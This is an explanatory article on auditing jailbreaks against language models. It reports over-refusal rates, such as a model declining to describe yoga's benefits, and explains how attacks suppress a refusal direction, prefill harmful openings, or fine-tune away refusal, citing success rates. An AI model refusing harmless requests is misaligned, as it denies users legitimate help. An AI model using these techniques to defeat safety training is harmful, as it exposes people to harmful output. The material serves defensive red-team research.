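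However, over-refusal shows only that a cue is enough to cause refusal. An attacker can succeed by avoiding the cue only if the model often fails to refuse without it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the attack format raised Llama's refusal of harmless requests from 10% to 99%. But Llama still refused 92% of harmful requests in plain text, so an attacker would gain little by avoiding the format.

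A cue can also have more influence on harmful requests than on harmless ones. *Mood Matters* (2026) examines grammatical mood, such as whether a request is a command or a question. The researchers strengthened a model's internal signal for commands while it processed harmful requests that were not phrased as commands. The model then refused every harmful request it had previously answered, but the same change affected only some of the harmless requests. An auditor who tested only harmless requests would have underestimated this cue's influence.

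The mirror test is least useful for cues that suppress refusal. If claiming to run a book club makes the assistant reveal more plots, the claim should also reduce refusals of harmless requests, but the assistant refuses only 4% of ordinary harmless requests, so that rate has little room to fall. The auditor can instead use harmless requests that the assistant often refuses by mistake, such as those containing "ending". If the book-club claim reduced their refusal rate from 40% to 15%, that would support the attacker's finding. In Chen and colleagues' study, the reaction to "Share" does not support the finding that a question word suppressed refusals, because each word has its own association in the training data.

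Some successful attacks have no counterpart among harmless requests. The opening-line assistant from the first section fails only when its reply does not begin with an apology, so it could get a perfect score on an over-refusal test and still have this weakness.

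## Tracing effective prompts to the refusal direction

Controlled rewriting can show that a word changes the target's decision, but not what it changes inside the target. The word may stop the bookshop assistant from detecting that a customer wants a spoiler, or the assistant may detect this and answer anyway. These faults look the same in the attack log but need different fixes. An auditor with access to the target's weights can try to tell them apart by reading its internal activations.

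### Activations and the difference in means

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activation. Each layer adjusts these numbers, so by the later layers, the activation of the last token in a prompt carries information about the whole prompt. A model with 8 billion parameters typically uses about 4,000 numbers per token, so we can picture an activation as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, and the further a point lies along a direction, the more strongly its concept is present.

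Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction for refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

r = average of h(x) over harmful prompts − average of h(x) over harmless prompts,

where h(x) is the activation for prompt x at a given layer and token. Whatever the two sets have in common, such as being instructions in English, roughly cancels out. Every systematic difference between them remains, whether or not it concerns harm.

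Each combination of layer and token gives a different candidate for r. The researchers tried every layer with each chat template token that follows the user's request. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while changing little else.

They then intervened in two ways. Let r̂ be the direction scaled to length 1, so that h · r̂ is the activation's coordinate along it. To remove the direction, they set this coordinate to zero at every layer and token:

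h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂.

Adding the refusal direction r at one layer changed the activation h to h′ = h + r. The experiments covered 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered harmful requests they normally refused when the direction was removed, and refused harmless requests when it was added. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

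Removing the direction had little effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics. But accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family, perhaps because some of the test's questions are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

The title's "single direction" is a little too strong for some of these models. With the direction removed, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of the requests in one benchmark, but to only 4.4% when the prompt included the model's default standing instructions, which contain explicit safety guidelines. Llama 2 evidently has another way to refuse. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the instructions made little difference (79.2% with them and 74.8% without). Arditi and colleagues also caution that they don't know what the direction means. They named it for its effect, and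 it could equally represent harm or danger.

### What successful attacks do to the direction

If removing the direction stops a model from refusing, an attack might work by having a similar effect through the wording of the prompt. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They applied four attack methods to 400 harmful requests. In one of them, a language model rewrites the request until it succeeds, which makes it the closest to a learned attacker. For each method, they took the requests x whose attacked version A(x) succeeded and calculated the mean shift:

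s = average of h(A(x)) − average of h(x).

They compared this shift with the reversed refusal direction by taking the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(s, −r) = −(s · r) / (|s| |r|).

A cosine of 1 means the attack moves activations exactly opposite to the refusal direction, and a cosine of 0 means it moves them at right angles to that direction. For all four methods, the cosine was well above that of a randomly constructed direction, except in the earliest layers.

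This is weaker evidence than it sounds. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude (1/√4096), so a shift's cosine with the refusal direction can be far above chance even when most of the shift lies in other directions. If the cosine were 0.3, only 9% of the shift's squared length would lie along the refusal direction. The average also covers only successful attacks. If failed attacks moved the activations just as far along that direction, the movement would not explain why the others succeeded. An auditor who has kept the failed attacks can check whether they did.

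Adding any text to a request might also weaken the refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues controlled for this in a small experiment with one model and one apparently meaningless string that stopped the model from refusing. They ran 128 harmful requests with this string, with random strings of the same length, and with nothing added. The refusal direction remained highly active with the random strings, but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the effective string. With that string, the parts of the model that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the added text.

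To test causation, Yu and colleagues ran the successful attacks again with the refusal direction restored. They replaced each activation's coordinate along the direction with c, the average coordinate for the original harmful requests:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂ + c r̂.

The rest of the activation stayed as the attack had left it. Restoring the refusal direction greatly reduced the success of all four methods, and the researchers concluded that attacks share a general mechanism of suppressing this one direction.

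Their defense, ReFAT, provides separate support. They fine-tuned each model to refuse plain harmful requests, with no attacks in the training data, and removed the refusal direction from the model's activations in half of the training passes. For Llama 3, the success rate of the attack that uses a language model fell from 29.9% to 11.5%, while ordinary refusal training on the same requests only lowered it to 29.1%. For Mistral, the rate fell from 69.7% to 21.8%, compared with 43.4% after ordinary training. Training the models to refuse without the direction should not have helped so much if the attacks worked in some unrelated way.

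The defense still failed against some prompts that led the model to reply in another language or in very colloquial English. A direction can represent only the contrast between the two sets of prompts used to compute it, and Yu and colleagues suspect that their set of harmless instructions was too narrow.

More recently, Coalson and Hong (2026) found a similar pattern in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. All six attack methods they tested lowered the average activation of the refusal direction on harmful prompts, by up to 83%. They describe current refusal training as "fail-open", like a lock that opens when the power goes out, because suppressing one of a model's several refusal-related features is often enough to make it comply.

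Their remedy is to find a refusal direction, remove it, train the model to refuse without it, and repeat the process with all earlier directions removed. In five models, this reduced the average success rate of the six attacks by 90% to 97%. The trained models still answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the bookshop assistant's activations have only two coordinates, and the refusal direction lies along the first. The assistant refuses whenever the first coordinate is larger than the second. All the numbers are invented.

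| | Activation | Assistant's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spoiler request | (4, 2) | Refuses |
| Typical harmless request | (1, 2) | Answers |
| Spoiler request after the attack | (1, 3) | Answers |
| Attacked request with the direction restored | (4, 3) | Refuses |
| Harmless request with the direction "restored" | (4, 2) | Refuses |

*Illustrative numbers.*

The attack moves the request from (4, 2) to (1, 3), a shift of (−3, 1). The reversed refusal direction is (−1, 0), so the cosine between the two is 3/√10, or about 0.95, and 90% of the shift's squared length lies along that direction. The assistant refuses again when the first coordinate is restored to 4 and the second is left at 3, so the attack appears to have worked by lowering the first coordinate.

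A second attack shows why this conclusion can be too strong. It moves the same request from (4, 2) to (3, 3.5), and the assistant answers because 3 is less than 3.5. The assistant refuses again if we restore only the first coordinate, which gives (4, 3.5), or only the second, which gives (3, 2). The attack therefore needed both changes, and an auditor who had tested only the refusal direction would have missed one of them.

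Restoration can show when an attack works entirely in some other way. If an attack moved the request to (4, 5), restoring the first coordinate would change nothing, and the assistant would still reveal the plot. Restoration worked against all four methods in the ReFAT study, which is evidence that none of them works entirely in some other way, provided that restoration doesn't cause refusals regardless of the request.

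### The control that restoration needs

The last row of the table shows how restoration could mislead. A harmless request, which has nothing to restore, ends up at exactly the same point as a typical spoiler request, and the assistant refuses it. This follows from the definition of r, since adding the difference between the two averages to the harmless average gives the harmful average. Models often refuse harmless requests after this change. Restoration gives an attacked request much the same value along r, so the refusal that follows may show only that a high value along r causes refusal, which Arditi and colleagues had already demonstrated.

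A useful control is to apply the same restoration to harmless requests, including some written in the style of the attack. If the target refuses these as well, the result is little evidence of how the attack worked. If it refuses the attacked requests but still answers the harmless ones, the attack probably depended on lowering activation along the refusal direction.

Yu and colleagues checked whether restoring the refusal direction harmed the models' general ability. Scores on a multiple-choice exam changed by less than one point, and ratings of open-ended answers hardly changed. Those ratings should have dropped sharply if the models had started refusing ordinary questions, so it seems they had not. However, the table labels the modified models with the paper's abbreviation for removing the direction, while the text describes restoring it. If the label is right, these results come from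 models with the direction removed and don't show whether restoring it harms general ability.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* includes the necessary controls for an attack that acts on the reply's opening words. Replacing the model's entire activation at the start of the reply with the average for harmful requests brought refusal back to 100%, but so did replacing it with the average for harmless requests. Any large disruption at that point was enough to break the attack, so the first result is not evidence that the replacement restored the model's recognition of harm.

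A more precise intervention, adding only the direction for harm, had a smaller effect. It raised refusal to 48%, from at most 7% under the attack alone. Random directions of the same length raised it to 14% on average, so about 34 points were specific to harm. The model also refused 12% of harmless requests after the change, compared with 3% for the random directions. The effect of individual random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, so an auditor who tried only one could have badly misjudged how much of the effect was specific to harm. The main experiment used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, but larger models would need the same controls.

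The value c is an average over many harmful requests, so a mild request may have had a much lower coordinate before the attack. Raising the attacked request's coordinate to c then gives the target a stronger signal than the original request did. An auditor can avoid this by restoring each attacked request to the coordinate its original version had.

### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

A low coordinate along the refusal direction could mean that the model no longer recognizes a request as harmful, or that it recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) distinguished the two by reading activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat template adds.

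Zhao and colleagues examined the models' hidden states on requests that the models had handled wrongly. When a model had answered a harmful request, its hidden state at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the template it resembled those for harmless requests that the model had answered. Harmless requests that a model had refused showed the opposite pattern. The hidden state at the end of the request therefore seems to reflect harmfulness, and the one at the end of the template the decision to refuse. This would fit the template effects found through controlled rewriting. If models form the decision while processing the template, removing the template should weaken refusal, which Zhao and colleagues also observed.

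Taking the difference in means at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine between them is only about 0.1. Adding either one makes the model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone can't show that they do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", although a direction that represented harm should have pushed the model toward "Certainly".

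In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may just make the model produce words that express refusal, and that what counts as refusing depends on the context. The objection suggests that this direction may be closer to the wording of a refusal than to a judgment about the request, but it doesn't undermine the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions.

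*HARC* measures both signals for three kinds of attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at a late layer where the two directions are nearly at right angles.

| Kind of attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt assigns the model a persona | Remains active | Suppressed |
| A language model rewrites the request | Suppressed | Remains active |
| The request appears as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

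*Signals at the end of the prompt for successful attacks, as reported in HARC.*

The second row seems to contradict the ReFAT study, which found that the same rewriting method suppressed the refusal direction. The choice of token may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues took their direction from the last token of the user's turn. If that token was the end of the request itself, their refusal direction would be closer to the harmfulness direction in the other two studies, and all the results would be consistent with rewriting suppressing the sense of harm. This is only a conjecture, because the models and layers also differed. An auditor who reports that an attack "suppressed the refusal direction" should state which token and layer the direction came from.

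*HARC* also found that the model recognizes harm again while writing its reply. During the first 32 tokens, the signals for the persona and rewriting attacks became similar to those of ordinary harmful replies, while the signals for the code attack recovered less. The model therefore has information it could use to stop, even when it missed the harm in the prompt. Training the signals to rise together at both stages reduced the average success of four attacks by a factor of about 4.7 in each of two models.

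### Refusals for different reasons

Models also refuse requests that are incomplete, ask for something they can't do, or treat them as human. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of prompts covering these cases and several kinds of harm. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost at right angles. Directions for harmful requests were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

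Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and both refusal rates approached 100% as the strength increased. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

The auditor can therefore run another control for restoration by adding the direction for incomplete questions to the attacked requests. If this stops the attacks just as effectively as restoring the safety direction, the auditor can't conclude from restoration that the attacks had suppressed a signal specific to safety.

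Removing a direction distinguishes categories of refusal better than adding one. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. An auditor should therefore build the direction from the same kind of refusal that the attack defeated. In the bookshop example, the auditor would contrast spoiler requests with ordinary questions about novels. A direction built from dangerous requests in a public benchmark might have little to do with spoilers.

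Some features that support refusal seem to become active only when others are removed. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo et al., 2025) used sparse autoencoders to find internal features whose removal made two models comply with harmful prompts. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it found 110 such features, but 77 were inactive on the harmful prompts where they seemed to matter. The model complied with 70% of the prompts when all 110 were removed, but with only 43% when the 77 were left in place. Removing the active features had apparently caused some of the inactive ones to activate and support refusal in their place. The same might happen when an attack suppresses a feature, so measuring the target's normal activations once may not reveal everything that supports refusal.

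### Detecting harm is the easy part

To test whether a target model still recognized the harm in an attacked prompt, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. But a high probe score can be weak evidence that the model has the relevant concept, as *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) shows in a study of political censorship in nine open models.

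Frank trained probes to separate 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 similar ones about other subjects, and they classified the training examples perfectly in every model and at every layer tested. A probe that separated food from technology did the same. In one model, probes trained on randomly shuffled labels also reached 100% at nearly every layer. This happens because a linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, and with 4,096 weights and 48 examples, it can fit almost any labeling.

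This illusion disappears when probes are tested on prompts left out of training. With shuffled labels, accuracy on those prompts was about 50%, which is chance. With the true labels, Frank ran a stricter test, training probes on five politically sensitive subjects and testing them on a sixth. Average accuracy was 94% to 100% at each model's best layer. Only the held-out subjects could show that the models had a general concept of political sensitivity. An auditor should likewise test a harmfulness probe on topics and attack styles absent from its training data, because high accuracy on known examples is not evidence that harm recognition survived an attack.

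Frank uses "routing" to mean the step from recognizing a concept to acting on it. Frank removed the direction for political sensitivity from four models to see whether the censorship would disappear. Three then gave accurate answers, but the fourth gave false ones 72% of the time, often describing the wrong historical event. Its factual knowledge seems to have been entangled with the censorship mechanism.

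The relationship between the directions for political sensitivity and safety also varied by developer. They were nearly at right angles in models from three companies (a cosine of about 0.05), but almost identical in the early layers of a model from a fourth (0.93). A direction taken from one model had no useful meaning in another. An auditor therefore has to measure routing separately in every target, even when the targets refuse the same prompts.

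Refusal is also only one possible outcome of routing. Across three generations of one model family, refusals of politically sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero, while the answers became more slanted. An audit of the refusal direction alone would have missed the change. Refusal training could similarly produce a model that gives safe but incomplete answers instead of refusing, as OpenAI's newer methods encourage. In such a model, a weak refusal signal doesn't necessarily mean that the answer was harmful.

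### Whether all attacks take the same route

The evidence so far suggests that most attacks suppress either the refusal signal or the harm signal. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) argues that the mechanisms are more varied. The study collected 10,800 attack attempts from 35 methods and trained probes to predict from the prompt's final activation whether an attempt would succeed.

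On new examples of familiar methods, the probes were right at least 70% of the time in all five models and more than 80% of the time in three. The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each method in turn. Accuracy on the omitted method usually averaged less than 70% and was often worse than guessing. The exception was one model that had received little safety training. These results suggest that the attacks do not all leave the same trace, because a probe trained on nine methods should have detected a shared trace in the tenth.

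Another explanation for the poor transfer is that the probe may have learned to recognize which method produced a prompt. Success rates varied greatly between methods (in one Llama model, the median was 4% and the maximum 40%), so recognizing the method would predict success fairly well, but it would be useless for a method the probe had never seen. To rule this out, the training data would need as many successes as failures for each method.

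The researchers also used the probes to change the models' behavior. They adjusted the activations until the probe predicted success or failure, then let the model reply. Adjustments based on non-linear probes, which can respond to combinations of activations, had larger and more reliable effects than those based on linear probes. The features that the non-linear probes found therefore had some influence on the models, and a single direction would not capture them fully.

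This result is compatible with a shared refusal direction, because attacks could begin in different ways and still end by suppressing the same signal. The probes would detect the initial differences, while the refusal direction would show whether the signal was suppressed. But the persona and rewriting attacks in *HARC* suggest that the final signals can also differ, so an auditor should calculate the shift separately for each style of prompt in the log. Averaging over all successful prompts could hide two mechanisms behind one moderate cosine.

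### From the direction back to the wording

An activation's coordinate along the refusal direction is a single number, and many different wordings can produce the same one. If shortening a prompt, making it more formal and removing the word "ending" each lower the coordinate from 4 to 2, the auditor can't tell from the coordinate which of these changes made an attack succeed. To find the wording responsible, the auditor has to either work backward through the model or change the prompt.

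In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse a range of attacks and compared its activations before and after training. One direction accounted for most of the change and predicted refusal. Directions that accounted for less of the change corresponded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories.

They then divided the activity along each direction into contributions from individual words. In one example, they traced a smaller direction mainly to "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical". This direction had a negative influence on the dominant direction (−0.108), while another, which they traced to words about the subject of the request, had a positive influence (0.517). This comes close to linking a surface cue to the refusal signal. It is also relevant to what safety training taught, because the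 study compares the model before and after that training. However, the researchers wrote this example themselves, and the scores come from decomposing the model's calculations for a fixed prompt. The scores can help choose which words to test, but they don't show what would happen if the attacker had written something else.

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, trace the intermediate steps by searching five models for individual features that support refusal. Turning off one feature could make a model comply with up to 82.5% of the harmful requests they tested. They also measured how strongly other active features suppressed each one. When an attacker model rewrote a refused request, this suppression rose two- to fourfold for the highest-scoring features, and their activation fell by up to 80%. For example, presenting a request as fiction can activate features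 for stories, which then suppress a feature that supports refusal.

The researchers checked this by strengthening the suppressing features without changing the prompt. The safety feature became less active and the model complied more often, while strengthening randomly chosen features did neither. This shows that suppression inside the model can cause compliance, but it doesn't show which words in the prompt triggered the suppression.

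Their method for ranking features has a weakness that an auditor should know about. The score is

CAP = z_drive × z_suppression × SC,

where z_drive measures how strongly the prompt pushes the feature toward activation, z_suppression how strongly other features hold it down, and SC how often turning it off changes a refusal into compliance. The first two are relative to the average feature and can be negative. Two negative numbers have a positive product, so a feature with unusually low drive and unusually little suppression can also get a high score. An auditor should look at the three parts separately before concluding that an attack suppressed a feature.

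The most direct approach is to combine these readings with controlled rewriting. Suppose the bookshop's auditor has three versions of a spoiler request and reads both signals for each:

| Version of the request | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "ending" | 5 | 4 | 96% |
| Says "last chapter" instead | 5 | 2 | 60% |
| Asks for a quiz about the culprit | 2 | 2 | 60% |

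*Illustrative numbers.*

The second and third versions have the same refusal signal and the same refusal rate but differ in their harmfulness signal. With "last chapter", the assistant still recognizes that the customer wants a spoiler but is less likely to refuse, so the owner should strengthen the link between recognition and refusal. With the quiz, the assistant partly fails to recognize the spoiler, so it needs training examples in which a quiz gives the plot away.

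The first two versions differ in one phrase, so the auditor can attribute the weaker refusal signal to that phrase. The quiz differs from the others in format, and it also mentions the culprit and omits the word "ending". The readings show that something in the quiz weakened the assistant's recognition of a spoiler, but the auditor would need further rewrites to find out what. The auditor would also need the same readings from before the assistant's fine-tuning to learn whether the owner's training examples were responsible.

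## Checking whether safety rests on the first words of the reply

The target's internal signals at the end of a prompt help predict whether it will refuse, but it writes its reply one token at a time, and each token influences the next. If refusal training mainly changed the first few tokens, any prompt that leads to a different opening may be enough to make the target comply.

### Measuring where training changed the model

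To measure whether safety training is shallow in output, Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the pretrained models that the developers had started from. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer written by another model, and fed the answer to both versions one token at a time. At each position k, they calculated

D(k) = Σ P(v | x, y₍<k₎) log [P(v | x, y₍<k₎) / P₀(v | x, y₍<k₎)],

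where x is the request, y₍<k₎ is the answer up to that point, and the sum runs over every possible next token v. P gives the probabilities after alignment and P₀ those before it. This is the same KL divergence that appears in the attacker's training penalty, here applied to one token at a time.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability that the bookshop assistant opens its reply to a spoiler request with an apology from 10% to 95%. If we count only two options, an apology and anything else, the divergence at that position is about 2.0. Ten words into a spoiler, fine-tuning has raised the probability of breaking off to apologize only from 1% to 2%, and the divergence is about 0.004. Fine-tuning has changed how the assistant begins its reply, but has barely changed how it continues a spoiler it has already started.

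Qi and colleagues found this pattern in both models, with much higher divergence over the first few tokens than later. Part of the early peak may be unrelated to safety, because fine-tuning also teaches a pretrained model to answer in the style of an assistant. An auditor can estimate that part by calculating the same curve for harmless requests.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that training would penalize.

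Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. When a model gives probability p to the correct next token, the training signal for that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.02, its signal is 0.98, while a later word with a probability of 0.95, because the refusal is already under way, gets a signal of 0.05. They prove that when later tokens are nearly certain and training steps are small enough, two common training methods leave the later predictions close to those of the original model. In the two Llama models they measured, the later probabilities were closer to 0.5 than to 1, so the theorem describes a tendency rather than exactly what happens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that later tokens get a weaker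 signal, partly because early tokens influence every prediction that follows.

### What happens after a different opening

The aligned Llama model began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases, and the aligned Gemma model began 96.7% with a single phrase. To test how much these openings mattered, Qi and colleagues made the pretrained models, which had no safety training, begin their replies with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful replies from the pretrained Llama model fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The pretrained model could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to teach it to start one.

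They then did the reverse with the aligned Llama, starting its reply with the first tokens of a harmful answer. It went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time when given five tokens and 57.0% of the time when given 40.

Further fine-tuning can also remove the protective opening. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, Llama's rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most. When Qi and colleagues strongly restricted changes to the first five tokens, the rate after the full fine-tuning was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the restriction. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports that harmful fine-tuning also lowered the probability of opening with a refusal in five models, from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07.

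Newer models have the same weakness to varying degrees. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that starting the reply with 25 tokens of a harmful answer reduced refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens.

### Training a model to recover

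Qi and colleagues tried to correct the weakness with recovery examples, in which a reply starts with harmful content and then turns into a refusal. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained Llama on the refusal alone half the time, and otherwise on the refusal after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained it on ordinary requests with its own earlier answers, to keep the rest of its behavior the same.

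After this training, the rate of harmful replies following a five-token harmful opening fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. An attack that adds an optimized string to the request and lets the model write its own opening succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%.

The recovery examples matter more than the additional refusals. When Lyu and colleagues gave the same Llama model more training on plain refusals, a 25-token harmful opening still led to harmful replies 75.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% after recovery training. But when the harmful passage came partway through a refusal, the recovery-trained model still continued it 18.4% of the time, a failure that an auditor who checks only the first sentence would miss. Training with harmful passages at varied positions reduced this rate to 2.7%.

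Recovery also becomes less reliable as the harmful text gets longer. Zhang and colleagues tested a recovery-trained version of Gemma-2 with 500 tokens of a harmful answer. It refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while the original model almost never did. Recovery training did not help against one automated method of rephrasing requests, which succeeded 94% of the time against the trained model and 92% against the original. Those prompts probably did more than change the opening of the reply, for example by making the harm harder to recognize.

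Models that fail to recover may still have the information they need to refuse. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the template markers that normally begin the assistant's turn into partly written harmful replies, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even 500 tokens into the reply. This fits the evidence from controlled rewriting that the template itself can act as a cue for refusal.

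### Reading the openings in an attack sample

To look for this weakness in the attack log, an auditor can sort the replies by whether they open with a refusal, an answer, or something neutral such as a heading. Successful replies that open without refusing aren't enough to show the weakness, because most harmful replies open that way whatever caused them, even when the target didn't detect the harm.

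A more useful measure is how often the target returns to refusing after a compliant opening. Calculating it requires all the replies that open compliantly, because the target never recovered in the harmful ones. Suppose 600 of 1,000 logged replies open without refusing, and 588 of those are harmful. The other 12 return to a refusal, so the recovery rate is 12/600, or 2%.

If replies that open with a refusal never become harmful, then

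P(harmful reply) = P(non-refusing opening) × [1 − P(recovery)].

Suppose an attack raises the chance of a non-refusing opening from 5% to 60%.

| | Plain request: 5% open without refusing | Attack: 60% open without refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Target recovers 2% of the time | 4.9% harmful | 58.8% harmful |
| Target recovers 80% of the time | 1% harmful | 12% harmful |

*Illustrative numbers.*

The attack has the same effect on the openings of both targets' replies, so it makes harmful replies 12 times as common for each. But the first target gives a harmful reply to most attacks, while the second usually corrects itself.

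An attack can also make recovery less likely. Suppose a target recovers from 80% of compliant openings after a plain request, but from only 2% after the attack prompt. The attack then raises harmful replies from 1% to 58.8%. The other two cells of the table show each effect alone. The rate would be 12% if the attack changed only the opening and 4.9% if it changed only recovery.

To find out which case applies, the auditor can take compliant openings from the log, place each one once after the plain request and once after the attack prompt, and have the target continue each version many times. If recovery is equally rare after both, the attack's wording mattered only because it changed the opening. If the target recovers much more often after the plain request, the wording also affected what came later, and the auditor should look for another cause.

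### Many wordings with one cause

Suppose the bookshop's attacker finds three kinds of prompts that work against the opening-line assistant, whose training covered only the first apology. One kind asks for a table of the characters' fates, another for a letter from the detective, and the third for a timeline of the final chapter. The prompts share little vocabulary, so an auditor would probably list three surface cues. Controlled rewriting would seem to confirm all three, because the assistant apologizes again when the auditor removes the requested format.

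Yet all three succeed because tables, letters and timelines don't normally begin with an apology. If the owner taught the assistant to refuse these three formats, the attacker could move on to a fourth. Recovery examples would address the shared cause. So a varied sample of attacks doesn't necessarily mean that the target has many separate weaknesses.

One way to test for a shared cause is to fix the first word of the reply and run all the attacks again. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fixed the first word as a defense in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*. They collected refusals from eight models and recorded the first token of each, which they call a safety trigger token. The most common one in every model was "I". It began 86% of refusals from Vicuna-7B and all of those collected from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

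The defense makes the model begin every reply with one of these tokens and then lets it continue normally. The table gives the results for two models and four of the eight attacks tested.

| Attack | Vicuna | Vicuna, first token fixed | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5, first token fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized string added to the request | 98% | 0% | 10% | 4% |
| Request rewritten by an attacker model | 88% | 6% | 78% | 34% |
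| Request moved into another scenario, first method | 100% | 6% | 84% | 38% |
| Request moved into another scenario, second method | 100% | 46% | 96% | 38% |

*Attack success rates in Gu and colleagues.*

For Vicuna, a single word nearly eliminated three very different attacks, which suggests they worked largely by changing how the reply began. The second scenario method still worked almost half the time, so its success must depend partly on something else. In Qwen2.5, the opening seems to explain only part of the last three attacks' success.

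Fixing the first token might make a model refuse everything, so it needs a control, as restoring the refusal direction does. Gu and colleagues measured how often models refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The rate rose only from 34% to 36% in Vicuna and from 2% to 4% in Qwen2.5, so starting with "I" did not make these two models refuse every request, but it rose from 12% to 20.8% in Gemma-2. The attack results depend on a search for refusal phrases, which can miss harmful text that follows an apology. Two people checked 50 apparently harmless replies per model and found no such cases.

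### Answer formats that leave no room to refuse

Some formats completely determine the first word of the reply. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They also asked each question several times without the answer options and recorded which ones the models refused. For Llama-3.1-8B, the token "I" began 99.5% of refusals and only 1.7% of other replies, so the probability of "I" as the first token is a convenient measure of whether the model is about to refuse.

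They then took open-ended questions that Llama usually refused and rewrote them as multiple choice. With only the question and its options, the probability of "I" was about 0.5. Adding an instruction to answer with a single letter lowered it to about 0.05, while adding a sentence that only described the task as multiple choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. The drop therefore came from requiring a single-letter answer, not from the options. The instruction worked equally well in the user's message and in the standing instructions.

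Llama's activations for these questions were also about a third as similar to the refusal direction in multiple-choice form as in open form. Disabling ten components that promote the answer letters raised the probability of "I" from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random components had little effect. This is evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but most of the refusal did not return. In Qwen3-8B, the letter instruction had a similar effect on the output, but disabling the corresponding components did not restore refusal.

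An auditor should be careful about counting these single-letter answers as failures, because they usually reveal less than a full explanation and a policy may permit them. The format matters more if the target also gives substantial harmful answers when a prompt dictates how the reply must begin.

### Making the decision before the reply

Developers can have the model decide whether to refuse before it starts its reply, instead of trying to make safety training deeper. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) instruct a model to write one line about the user's intent and another with its decision, and then to reply accordingly. They train it with reinforcement learning on conversations known to be harmful or harmless. In one version, the reward depends only on whether the written decision is correct.

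This version raised Llama-3.1-8B's average rate of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% across five tests of attacks spread over several messages. However, over-refusal rose from 10% to 20.4% on one benchmark and from 30% to 54.4% on another.

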